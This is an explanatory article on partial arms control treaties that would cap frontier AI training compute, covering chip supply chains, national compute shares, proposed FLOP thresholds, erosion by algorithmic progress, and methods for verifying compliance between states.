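# Partial arms control treaties for frontier AI compute

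## Frontier AI compute and treaties with limited membership

A partial arms control treaty for frontier AI compute would bind some states to limit the computing power ("compute") they use to build the most advanced AI systems, while other states able to build such systems stayed outside it. Arms control has often worked with few members. When the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers in 1972, Britain, France and China accepted no limits. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) point out in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that proposals for agreements on AI have multiplied since 2023. Compute is attractive to limit because inspectors can count it.

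### Training compute and its units

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* defines "frontier AI" as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced models across many tasks. Under this definition, a model at the frontier one year may be ordinary two years later. A treaty needs a more stable criterion, and the usual choice is the amount of computation used to train a model.

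A model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are adjustable numbers, often hundreds of billions of them. To train the model, the developer feeds it data, measures its errors, adjusts the weights to reduce those errors, and repeats the cycle an enormous number of times. Nearly all of this work consists of multiplications and additions. Each of these is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP in it. Chip makers use a similar unit, FLOP per second, for speed. The two measures differ in the same way as the distance a car has driven and its speed.

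The link between the two explains why frontier training takes so many chips:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of full speed achieved)

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model near the frontier of its day, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Nvidia's H100 is the standard chip for comparison. *Article II* of the draft treaty on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, rates 16 H100s at 15,840 trillion operations per second, or 990 trillion each. Chips in real training runs fall well short of full speed, and Scher and colleagues assume 50% in their cost estimates. At that speed, one H100 would need about 256 years to complete a run of DeepSeek-R1's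 size, and a thousand would need about three months. A run a hundred times larger would need 100,000 H100s for three months. Scher and colleagues give a 2025 price of roughly $500,000 for 16 H100s, so the chips alone would cost about $3 billion.

The chips also have to exchange partial results constantly over fast links, so developers pack them together in data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, estimates that a facility with 10,000 H100s or their equivalent draws about 10 megawatts around the clock.

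The main argument for limiting compute by treaty rests on these physical demands. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that data and algorithms are easy to copy, whereas a government can detect large clusters of chips, count them and withhold them from others. The Board also finds that compute is essential to developers. The amount they use to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade.

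Because chips differ, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing capacity. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* converts 197,789 of Nvidia's older A100 chips into 62,363 H100-equivalents, so about three A100s count as one H100. The unit is based on rated arithmetic speed, but a chip's usefulness also depends on its memory and on how fast it communicates with other chips. This limitation matters most for inference, the running of a model after training. *AI chips*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, reports that capacity for inference by AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. A treaty that counted only H100-equivalents would miss much of that growth.

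### Who makes the chips

An AI chip passes through several companies in several countries before it reaches a data centre, and some steps have very few suppliers.

American companies design most AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* covers five designers that together account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei. Nvidia alone supplies over 60% of the total, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

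Most of the designers do not own a leading-edge factory. They send their designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer that makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN board. TSMC prints circuits onto silicon wafers with lithography machines. For the finest patterns, it needs extreme-ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes as stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. In the last step, called advanced packaging, a manufacturer joins the processor and memory into a single unit. TSMC does most of this work as well. Memory can limit chip production as much as fabrication does. Epoch AI estimates that without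 foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028.

This chain alone does not show which countries a treaty needs as members, because a company's factories may be outside its home country. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements and records, for each country, the positions held by companies headquartered there and those accounted for by activity on its territory. Switzerland has nine positions through its companies and one through activity on its territory, while Vietnam has one and four respectively. Liu and Turobov add that neither link by itself gives a government control. Most governments also do not recognise Taiwan as a state, so a treaty open only to states would need a special arrangement to cover the territory where TSMC does most of its manufacturing.

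### Which countries hold the chips

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that roughly 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used fewer than 4 million. Most AI chips were therefore not used by these three developers, and a treaty that tracked every chip would reach well beyond frontier training. The stock has grown a good deal since then, and Epoch AI estimates that new capacity doubles about every nine months.

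The most recent national shares come from Epoch AI, which used customs and production records to calculate in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. About 18% went to all other countries. The American share is rising. *Chart of the Week*, a Banyan Hill investment newsletter that relays the same data, puts it at 60% to 63% a year for 2022 to 2024, about 72% for 2025 and 78% for the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips by number, but they were less powerful.

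Other ways of counting give China anything from 5% to 15%:

- By ownership, Chinese companies held just over 5% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.
- By location of large clusters, China had 15% in May 2025 and the United States about three-quarters, in Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country*.

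The ownership figure omits a large amount of compute. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Rented compute is even harder to measure. iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that by the end of 2026 China would get about 24% of its computing capacity through remote access to data centres abroad, three-quarters of them in Southeast Asia. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a supercomputer's location does not determine who uses it. For example, a chip in Malaysia may belong to an American company and train a Chinese model.

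On each of these counts, the United States has at least five times China's share, and no third country comes close to either. But negotiators who want a treaty to cover "China's compute" would have to specify whether they mean chips located in China, owned by Chinese companies or used by them.

### What makes a treaty partial

A partial treaty binds only some of the states able to do what it restricts. A compute treaty would not be partial just because a state with no chips and no means of getting them had not joined. If that state later built or rented a large cluster, the treaty would become partial, even if its text and membership stayed the same.

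"Partial" can also describe a treaty's scope, meaning the activities it restricts. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 got its name because it banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. It was also partial in membership, because France and China refused to join. Members could close a gap in scope by amending the treaty, for example if every state had capped training but not inference. But if the United States and China capped both and a capable third state stayed out, an amendment would help only if the third state agreed to it.

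Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out how treaties work, provides that a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a non-member without its consent. Article 35 requires the non-member to accept any obligation expressly and in writing. The United States never ratified the Convention, but it regards many of its provisions as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined.

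Members can decide how to treat outsiders, within the limits of their other obligations, and many proposals rely on this freedom. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a "Secure Chips Agreement" whose participants would keep the most advanced chips from states that had not joined. *Article VI*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, would let members sell chips and chip-making equipment to each other but not to non-members. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the same source, goes further and reserves certain AI infrastructure, under international supervision, for members alone. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, such a clause would not bind a non-member that ran the reserved chips. Members could choose how to respond, but they would have to justify their response under some other rule, such as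 the UN Charter's law on the use of force.

### Four kinds of membership

Much depends on which states are in and which are out. Four arrangements cover most of the possibilities.

A treaty limited to the main rivals would bind the United States and China. Together they have received about 82% of the AI compute supplied since 2022, so the treaty would cover most of the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues build their proposal around these two states but do not think the two would be enough on their own. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that a US–China pause without global enforcement would lose its effect in a couple of years, when the next actor caught up. Both estimates are rough and come from advocates of a worldwide halt, but comparing them gives a sense of how much time adding the main rival might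 gain.

A second arrangement binds one bloc but not its rival. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls for a supply-chain coalition of democracies that would admit AI services to its markets only if they met verifiable safety standards. It proposes using market access for enforcement because it predicts that controls on compute will weaken as algorithms improve. A bloc of the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea would cover nearly every critical step in chip production. A bloc around China would start with about a tenth of the compute and a much weaker chip industry.

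Middle powers could also agree among themselves, without either superpower. They would begin with at most the 18% of compute that lies outside the United States and China, and American cloud companies own part of that. They also could not easily outspend the leaders. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* expects five American companies to make more than $700 billion in capital investments in 2026 and concludes that no coalition of middle powers could approach that amount. Their place in the supply chain is a better asset, because ASML is Dutch and two of the three big memory makers are South Korean.

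In the widest form of partial treaty, nearly every state joins and a few hold out. The standard example is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. The essay Keep the Future Human describes one way to reach a similar result for AI. The United States, China and any other country able to make advanced chips would negotiate first, then draw others in by offering members technical support and restricting non-members' access to high-end hardware. The holdouts might own only a small share of the world's chips, but because the total is growing fast, that share can still be enough for a dangerous training run.

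### The position in December 2026

No binding international agreement appears to limit training compute as of December 2026. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a paper from November, still models a pause between two rival countries as a hypothetical case. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes a G7 summit at Évian with AI executives at the leaders' table and a first UN dialogue on AI governance in Geneva. In September, the United States and China announced their own dialogue. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened a binding AI treaty for signature in September 2024, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. Countries outside Europe may join, but China took no part in the negotiations. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least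 three of them by Council members, and binds only the parties that ratify it. They commit to keeping AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention does not cap compute, and its parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

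## What a compute limit restricts and how it loses force

No treaty is in force, so the published drafts are the best guide to what a limit on compute would contain. They restrict four quantities: the total FLOP in a training run, the processing speed of a cluster, the number of chips in one place, and the number of chips that factories produce.

A cap on total training FLOP comes closest to what negotiators care about. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by their capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training, so they use FLOP as a proxy. They cite the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty as a precedent, which capped US and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The drawback is that training FLOP add up over weeks or months, so inspectors need evidence of past computation as well as a chance to inspect the chips.

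A limit on processing speed applies to the hardware itself, so a developer could still complete a large run, but slowly, which would give other states more time to notice and respond. Limiting the number of chips in one place has nearly the same effect, and inspectors can check it by counting them. A production cap slows the growth of the total stock of chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let the treaty's governing council, initially the United States and China, limit annual output. Factories could replace ageing chips and add some for approved uses, but no member could stockpile chips and then withdraw. A production cap would also affect non-members that buy chips from members, but it would not restrict chips already sold.

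### Thresholds in four proposals

For *How to Catch a GPU*, Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten compiled the thresholds in four proposals. Two are the draft by Scher and colleagues and Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*. The other two, both from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues and *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues. The approximate chip counts in the table assume that an H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second.

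| Proposal | Bans training above | Bans speeds above | Licenses or monitors training above | Licenses or monitors speeds above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | none | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) | 10^25 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP/s (100 H100s) |
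| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) | 10^25 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) |

At the lower levels, Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre would require a licence, while Scher and colleagues would require monitoring.

The highest ban threshold is a thousand times the lowest. Nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and no experiment can yet show which threshold is right. Scher and colleagues set theirs slightly below the compute of models near the frontier in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, to leave a margin in case algorithms improved. By their count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that threshold by mid-2025.

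### From FLOP to chip-days

A cap on FLOP can be compared with a cap on hardware by converting FLOP into chip-days, the work that one chip does in a day. At 10^15 FLOP per second and 40% utilisation (the share of full speed achieved), one chip performs about 3.46 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 28,900 chip-days. The run would take about five years on 16 chips, 29 days on 1,000, or about seven hours on 100,000.

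A cluster running at Aguirre's maximum speed would reach his 10^27 FLOP ceiling in about 290 days. At the maximum speed in *A Narrow Path*, a single cluster would take almost eight years to reach the same total, so the speed limit would constrain most developers long before the FLOP limit did.

It also explains why Scher and colleagues combine their FLOP thresholds with a cap of 16 H100-equivalents on any cluster outside a monitored facility. Without the cap, the owner of a thousand undeclared chips could break the ban in a month, whereas a single 16-chip cluster would need five years on the assumptions used above. Scher and colleagues estimate two years, because they assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs about twice as fast as the 16-bit arithmetic used above. On their assumptions, 16 chips reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about a week.

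The proposed limit of 16 H100s is a compromise. Few individuals own that many, so it would affect few hobbyists, and a much lower limit would be harder to enforce because small clusters are hard to find. Scher and colleagues say, however, that the limit might have to fall to eight.

### How algorithmic progress erodes a cap

A FLOP cap stays fixed while researchers learn to do more with each FLOP. They find better network designs, better training methods and better data, and the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls. If it falls by a constant factor each year, the time until a capability fits under the cap is:

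years = log(FLOP needed today ÷ cap) ÷ log(yearly factor)

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today and a treaty sets the cap at 10^24. If the compute required falls threefold a year, developers could reach the capability without breaking the treaty after about 4.2 years. If it falls sixfold a year, they could do so after about 2.6 years.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a second stage, in which the compute needed to train the same model has fallen so far that developers can use small clusters that nobody monitors. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, so this stage begins roughly when the requirement falls to that level.

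| Yearly fall in compute needed | 10^26 FLOP falls to 10^24 after | 16 H100s could do the run in a year after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 5.6 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 3.5 years |
| 16 times | 1.7 years | 2.2 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 1.5 years |

Chips also improve, and Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that computation per dollar rises by a factor of about 1.3 each year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain from algorithms, this cuts the cost of a given capability to just over a quarter of what it was a year earlier.

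The range of rates in the table is wide because the estimates disagree. The standard figure of about three times a year comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which covers models from 2012 to 2023. It examines pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns general patterns from a large body of data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly two to six times a year.

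In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to a single scale of capability. This let them compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmark. Their estimates of efficiency gains were higher than earlier ones, though broadly consistent with them. The method assumes that one number can summarise a model's abilities, which they acknowledge is a simplification.

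The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which employs Barnett and produced the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, gives a far higher estimate. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the training compute needed to match a capability level someone has already reached fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year from 2023 to 2025. The estimate includes training after the initial stage. This measure is relevant to a treaty because a cap fails once a follower can reach a dangerous level with little compute. But in a LessWrong discussion of the post, a critic called the figure an overestimate. Developers may tune later models to the benchmarks, and benchmark questions may leak into training data. Later models also tend to do more reasoning when they run, which may replace some training compute with compute that the estimate leaves out.

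Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more. It notes that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by close to a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the gain may come from better data, which would make "algorithmic progress" partly a misnomer.

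All these figures come from years when compute was growing fast, and a treaty would change that. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that two innovations could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. One was replacing an older type of network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and training data. Both gave larger benefits at larger scales. If that pattern holds, efficiency would improve more slowly under a low cap than it has in the past. However, the finding relies partly on extrapolation, and it matters less if some capable states stay outside the treaty and keep building larger clusters.

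### Compute that a training cap can miss

The effect of a training cap depends on what counts as training. After pre-training, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. A treaty that counted only pre-training would leave this stage unlimited. The draft by Scher and colleagues counts any process that optimises a model's weights, including reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. It also sets a cap of 10^23 FLOP on further training of models that predate the treaty, because many of them are freely available and no treaty could recall them. *A Narrow Path* would instead require a licence for any modification that increases a model's capabilities. The cap by Scher and colleagues applies to each run, and their articles on definitions and training do not specify whether several runs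 on the same model count towards a single total. Unless negotiators settle this, a developer could divide one large run into many small ones.

Inference is harder to cover. A developer can get better answers from a finished model by letting it reason for longer, and a training cap does not count that compute. Barnett notes that large amounts of inference may still need large clusters, which a treaty would already monitor. But a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at around one terabyte. A cluster of 16 H100s, just within the limit set by Scher and colleagues, has 1.28 terabytes of memory and could hold such a model. Their draft permits this because they do not consider existing models dangerous enough to restrict. If someone trained a model that was dangerous enough, a cap on training would come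 too late, because nobody has a reliable way to prove that every copy has been deleted.

Distillation combines training and inference. A developer runs a strong model, collects its answers, and trains a second model to imitate them. The second training run can be much smaller than the first, because the answers supply part of what the second model would otherwise have to learn from raw data. If the cap counts only compute used to adjust weights, it excludes the compute used to produce the answers. Distillation mainly helps developers who are behind catch up. This is a particular problem for a partial treaty, because a non-member with few chips could learn from models that members trained before the cap or still offer online.

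The remaining gap is distributed training, in which a developer splits one run across several sites. At 40% utilisation, five sites with 16 H100s each could together perform 10^24 FLOP in a year if slow connections between them caused no delay. In practice they do, but researchers are reducing the slowdown. Barnett cites a 2026 project by Lidin and colleagues that pre-trained a model with 72 billion weights over the internet. To address distributed training, Scher and colleagues define a cluster to include chips at separate sites if they work together on one task or have links faster than 25 gigabits per second. They also cap the cluster's total memory. These rules make the practice illegal, but a government still has to detect it. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious data traffic, though he expects a competent adversary might evade detection.

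### Lower thresholds and regular revision

The simplest way to counter this erosion is to lower the cap as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, negotiators would have to lower a cap of 10^24 FLOP to 10^22 in a little over four years to hold capability constant. The lower cap would cover runs that 16 chips can finish in a week or two. Each reduction would also bring more companies, universities and countries under the treaty. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that hidden facilities become much harder to detect as they shrink.

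Members also have to lower the cap as training becomes more efficient, at a rate nobody can measure well. If they cut the cap threefold each year while the true rate was sixteenfold, after two years it would be about 28 times too high. Scher and colleagues propose to estimate the rate from training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors would approve the methods in advance, and the treaty's technical body would test the resulting models to see how much capability a given amount of compute now produces. In an emergency, the head of that body could change a threshold at once for 30 days. After that, the change would need the approval of the governing council, where the United States and China would each have a veto, so either could keep a loose cap that benefited it.

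### The case for and against research restrictions

A more controversial response is to slow algorithmic progress. The draft by Scher and colleagues would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, along with work on distributed training and better AI chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Applied work, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

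The case for restricting research rests partly on the steady erosion of the compute limit described above and partly on the risk of a sudden jump in efficiency. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the transformer alone cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of ordinary progress. Treaty members might get little warning of a similar discovery. A wholly different approach to AI might also need far less compute from the start. Barnett concludes that governments would need some research restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months.

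Supporters add that few people are involved. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Governments have restricted research before. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when private citizens produced it.

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Courts have never clearly tested whether the American secrecy rule is constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case against a magazine that planned to publish an account of the hydrogen bomb. Enforcement would also be difficult because, although a large laboratory is hard to hide, a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a new approach unnoticed. If most of the gains come from better data, as Epoch AI suggests,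 the rules would also have to cover how developers select and generate data, which resembles much everyday software work.

Some critics could also argue that a compute cap already limits much of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports a review of past advances, which found that the largest ones needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Researchers limited to small runs might therefore make few major discoveries. This argument is strongest when the treaty covers every large cluster, and it weakens if AI systems begin to do the research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a feedback loop in which AI improves its own software so quickly that limits on hardware no longer matter. Whether such a loop is possible remains disputed, but rules aimed at human researchers would do little to stop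 it.

A partial treaty is also weakened because research crosses borders more easily than chips do. Scientists in a non-member state could publish research that reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability everywhere, including in member states that had banned the same research. Barnett warns that researchers might also move to countries that refuse to cooperate. Members would then have to keep lowering their own caps in response to discoveries they could not prevent.

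## How member states can check each other

Wherever members set a cap, each of them will want to know whether the others observe it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into four claims that a verifier has to confirm:

1. The member used its declared chips as it says it did.
2. Those uses comply with the rules.
3. The declared chips did no other large job.
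4. The member has no large clusters that it has not declared.

If all four claims are true, the member cannot have broken the treaty on a large scale. A state that wants to cheat will lie in whichever claim the others check least well, so the system is about as reliable as its weakest check.

Finding hidden sites depends heavily on satellites and intelligence agencies. The easiest way to understand the checks on declared chips is to follow one chip from the factory until its owner scraps it.

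### From the factory to the data centre

Member states can track AI chips from the point of manufacture. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants that fabricate leading AI chips, so a treaty body could monitor them all. The manufacturer would give each chip a unique number, enter its owner and destination in an international registry, and ship it in packaging that shows any attempt to open it. The registry would also record each later sale.

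A registry alone shows only what companies have reported. It is weakest for chips sold before the treaty, which have no record of custody. Governments would have to trace those millions of chips through inspections and owners' declarations.

Once chips reach a data centre, inspectors count them and compare a random sample of serial numbers with the registry. They can also check the building's plans for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does at nuclear sites. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines each of the agency's tools as a possible model for AI.

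A chip count is accurate only for the day of the visit, because an operator could move chips to another site the next morning. Cameras and joint monitoring of the entrances would help detect such moves. Rivals have agreed to similar monitoring before. The START treaty of 1991 let the United States and the Soviet Union keep permanent monitors outside certain missile plants.

Members can also respond to suspicion with a challenge inspection, which lets one member demand access to a site at short notice. Six of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* include this method. It requires that a member already has reason to suspect a site, and the host may try to remove evidence before the inspectors arrive. A treaty could discourage delay by treating a refusal as a violation in itself.

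Chips could also report their location remotely. A server sends the chip a signal and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret digital key. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. That may be enough to identify a region, but not a building. Anyone who extracted the key could make a different device answer in the chip's place.

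### Power and network measurements

Inspectors can know where a chip is without knowing what it is computing. They can rule out prohibited work at a data centre by confirming that it is disconnected from power, and *How to Catch a GPU* treats complete shutdown as the last resort when other checks leave doubt. But shutdown also stops lawful work, so most proposals aim to identify prohibited work while the rest continues.

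Sensors outside the chip can provide some of the evidence. A power meter shows roughly how hard the chip is working. A network tap, a device on the link between machines, copies a sample of the data they exchange. Operators could add both to existing data centres, although a tap that captured all traffic between chips would require manufacturers to redesign some of the surrounding hardware. Taps are also of little use if the operator encrypts the traffic and keeps the key.

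The main difficulty is telling training from inference, because both consist of the same basic arithmetic. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could disguise training as inference with a modest loss of speed, for example 20%. They suggest that an inspector read the code once while recording power and network activity, then check that later measurements match. The operator would have to show its code again after every major change.

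Verifiers can combine these measurements in what researchers call compute accounting:

unexplained chip-days = chip-days available − chip-days used by verified work

The computing that monitoring can't account for has to be too small for a prohibited run. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 H100s and the measurements have a margin of error of 1%. The operator could hide the work of 1,000 chips. At 40% utilisation, those chips would take 29 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, the lowest proposed threshold for a ban, and about 79 years to reach 10^27 FLOP, the highest. The same sensors could therefore be accurate enough to verify a high cap but not a low one.

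Honest developers may also use more compute than they declare. To save memory, they often repeat some calculations during training, so a run declared at 10^25 FLOP may actually use 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A cheater could give the same explanation for an extra 5 × 10^24 FLOP that was really used for a secret run.

Baker and colleagues limit their claims to work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. Three thousand H100s perform about 10^25 FLOP in three months, so even a complete version of their system might miss a run of 10^24 FLOP.

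Another approach is to make prohibited work physically difficult. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing chips into pods, for example of 128 chips each, with fast links inside each pod and slow links to everything else. A pod could still serve users, because text takes little bandwidth. Several pods could not easily train one model together, because they would have to keep exchanging adjustments to billions of weights over the slow links. Inspectors would check the network equipment without needing to see any code.

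Slow links between pods are also better suited to a high cap than a low one, because one pod of 128 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP by itself in about seven and a half months. They would hamper lawful services that handle images or video, and progress in distributed training could make them less effective.

### Re-running declared work

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* proposes a more exact check and was the starting point for much of the later work on monitoring compute. In this scheme, the developer saves the model's weights at intervals during training and records the data, code and settings used between saves. The chips' memory also stores short digital fingerprints of the weights, which link the record to particular hardware.

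After the developer submits the record, the verifier picks some intervals at random. For each one, it loads the weights saved at the start, repeats the computation, and compares the result with the weights saved at the end. The two only need to match closely, because chips can round numbers slightly differently.

Sampling reduces the computation needed for verification. Suppose a developer divides a run of 10^24 FLOP into 10,000 intervals and falsifies 1% of them. A verifier who re-runs 300 intervals chosen at random has a 95% chance of picking at least one false interval, using 3% of the original computation. That would take 100 H100s about nine days.

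Proof-of-training protocols, sometimes called proof of learning, build on this method. They are meant to show that a finished model came from the declared data and code through an unbroken series of steps. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to forge a record of a training run that never took place. Researchers have proposed further tests to expose forgeries, but have not shown that these tests would catch a state's forgeries.

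Even a flawless proof shows only that the declared run happened. The operator might have done a second run on the same chips, so the verifier still needs compute accounting to show that there was no time for one.

### Verification hardware in or beside the chip

Some AI chips already have security features that could help verify what the chips were used for. Secure boot prevents a chip from starting with unapproved system software. Confidential computing lets an approved program process data without revealing the data to other parties. With both, a chip could sign a certificate recording which model, code and data produced a result.

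Baker and colleagues consider security features built into chips potentially the most precise verification method, but doubt that current chips could withstand attacks by a determined state. They cite a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security module with a laptop in 2020. Manufacturers often cannot repair such flaws in chips they have already sold, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

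Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would move the checks to a separate processor beside the AI chip. Both would sit in an enclosure, and tampering with the enclosure would disable the chip. The processor could record the contents of the chip's memory, control which other chips it communicates with, or require a licence that expires unless an authority renews it. If nobody could defeat the enclosure, members could govern the chip without knowing its location.

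Rival states would have to trust the same device, and each would fear that the other had hidden a weakness in it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that two blocs each supply a processor and that the device lock whenever the processors' outputs differ. They would also place one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. A backdoor in one bloc's part would then be of little use without a matching backdoor in the other's.

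Representatives of both blocs would also watch the factory, and testers would examine about one device in a thousand. The chance that this sample includes at least one compromised device is:

1 − (1 − sampling rate)^(number of compromised devices)

The chance of testing at least one compromised device is 63% for a batch of 1,000 and below 10% for a batch of 100, and the testers would still have to find the flaw. A 37% chance of missing a batch of 1,000, which is large enough to break a low cap, seems high. Testing five devices in a thousand would reduce it to less than 1%. Aarne and Petrie would add other safeguards, such as assigning devices to customers at random so that a cheater could not count on buying the compromised batch.

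Licences create a separate danger, since whoever renews them can switch off a rival's chips. One remedy is to require several parties to approve a shutdown. Baker and colleagues also describe a system in which the verifier sees each licence but cannot refuse it.

When an owner retires a chip, inspectors need to see it destroyed. A chip falsely reported as destroyed could be used in a secret cluster. If the treaty capped production but allowed replacements, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does, the false report would also let the owner get a new chip.

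### Whistleblowers and interviews

A large violation would also involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in papers on leading models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Data centre technicians and suppliers may also notice a violation. A treaty could give these people regular private meetings with inspectors, and reward and legally protect those who report violations.

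If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%, compared with 18% for a team of 20. Real chances are not independent, because a government would select loyal staff and watch them. Baker and colleagues therefore call the reliability of these methods unclear. They also expect whistleblowing to become less effective if AI systems take over more of the engineering.

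Interviews can expose contradictions between coworkers' accounts even when nobody intends to reveal anything. But unrestricted questions may also reveal secrets unrelated to the treaty, so the parties would have to agree on a narrow range of questions. Better lie detectors might make the answers more reliable, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them, because governments could easily abuse them.

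People can also reveal attempts to defeat the technical checks. For instance, altering a chip's design normally requires several approvals inside the manufacturer and leaves written records.

### How ready the methods are

The table gives the feasibility ratings and development times from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The times start from November 2024 and assume that governments make a serious effort.

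| Method | Present state | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry and chip counts | Existing techniques, no treaty use for AI | High | Under 1 year |
| Monitoring of entrances | Precedent in missile treaties | High | Under 2 years |
| Bandwidth limits on pods | Design based on existing equipment | High | Under 1 year |
| Matching power and network readings to a baseline | Research | High | Under 2 years |
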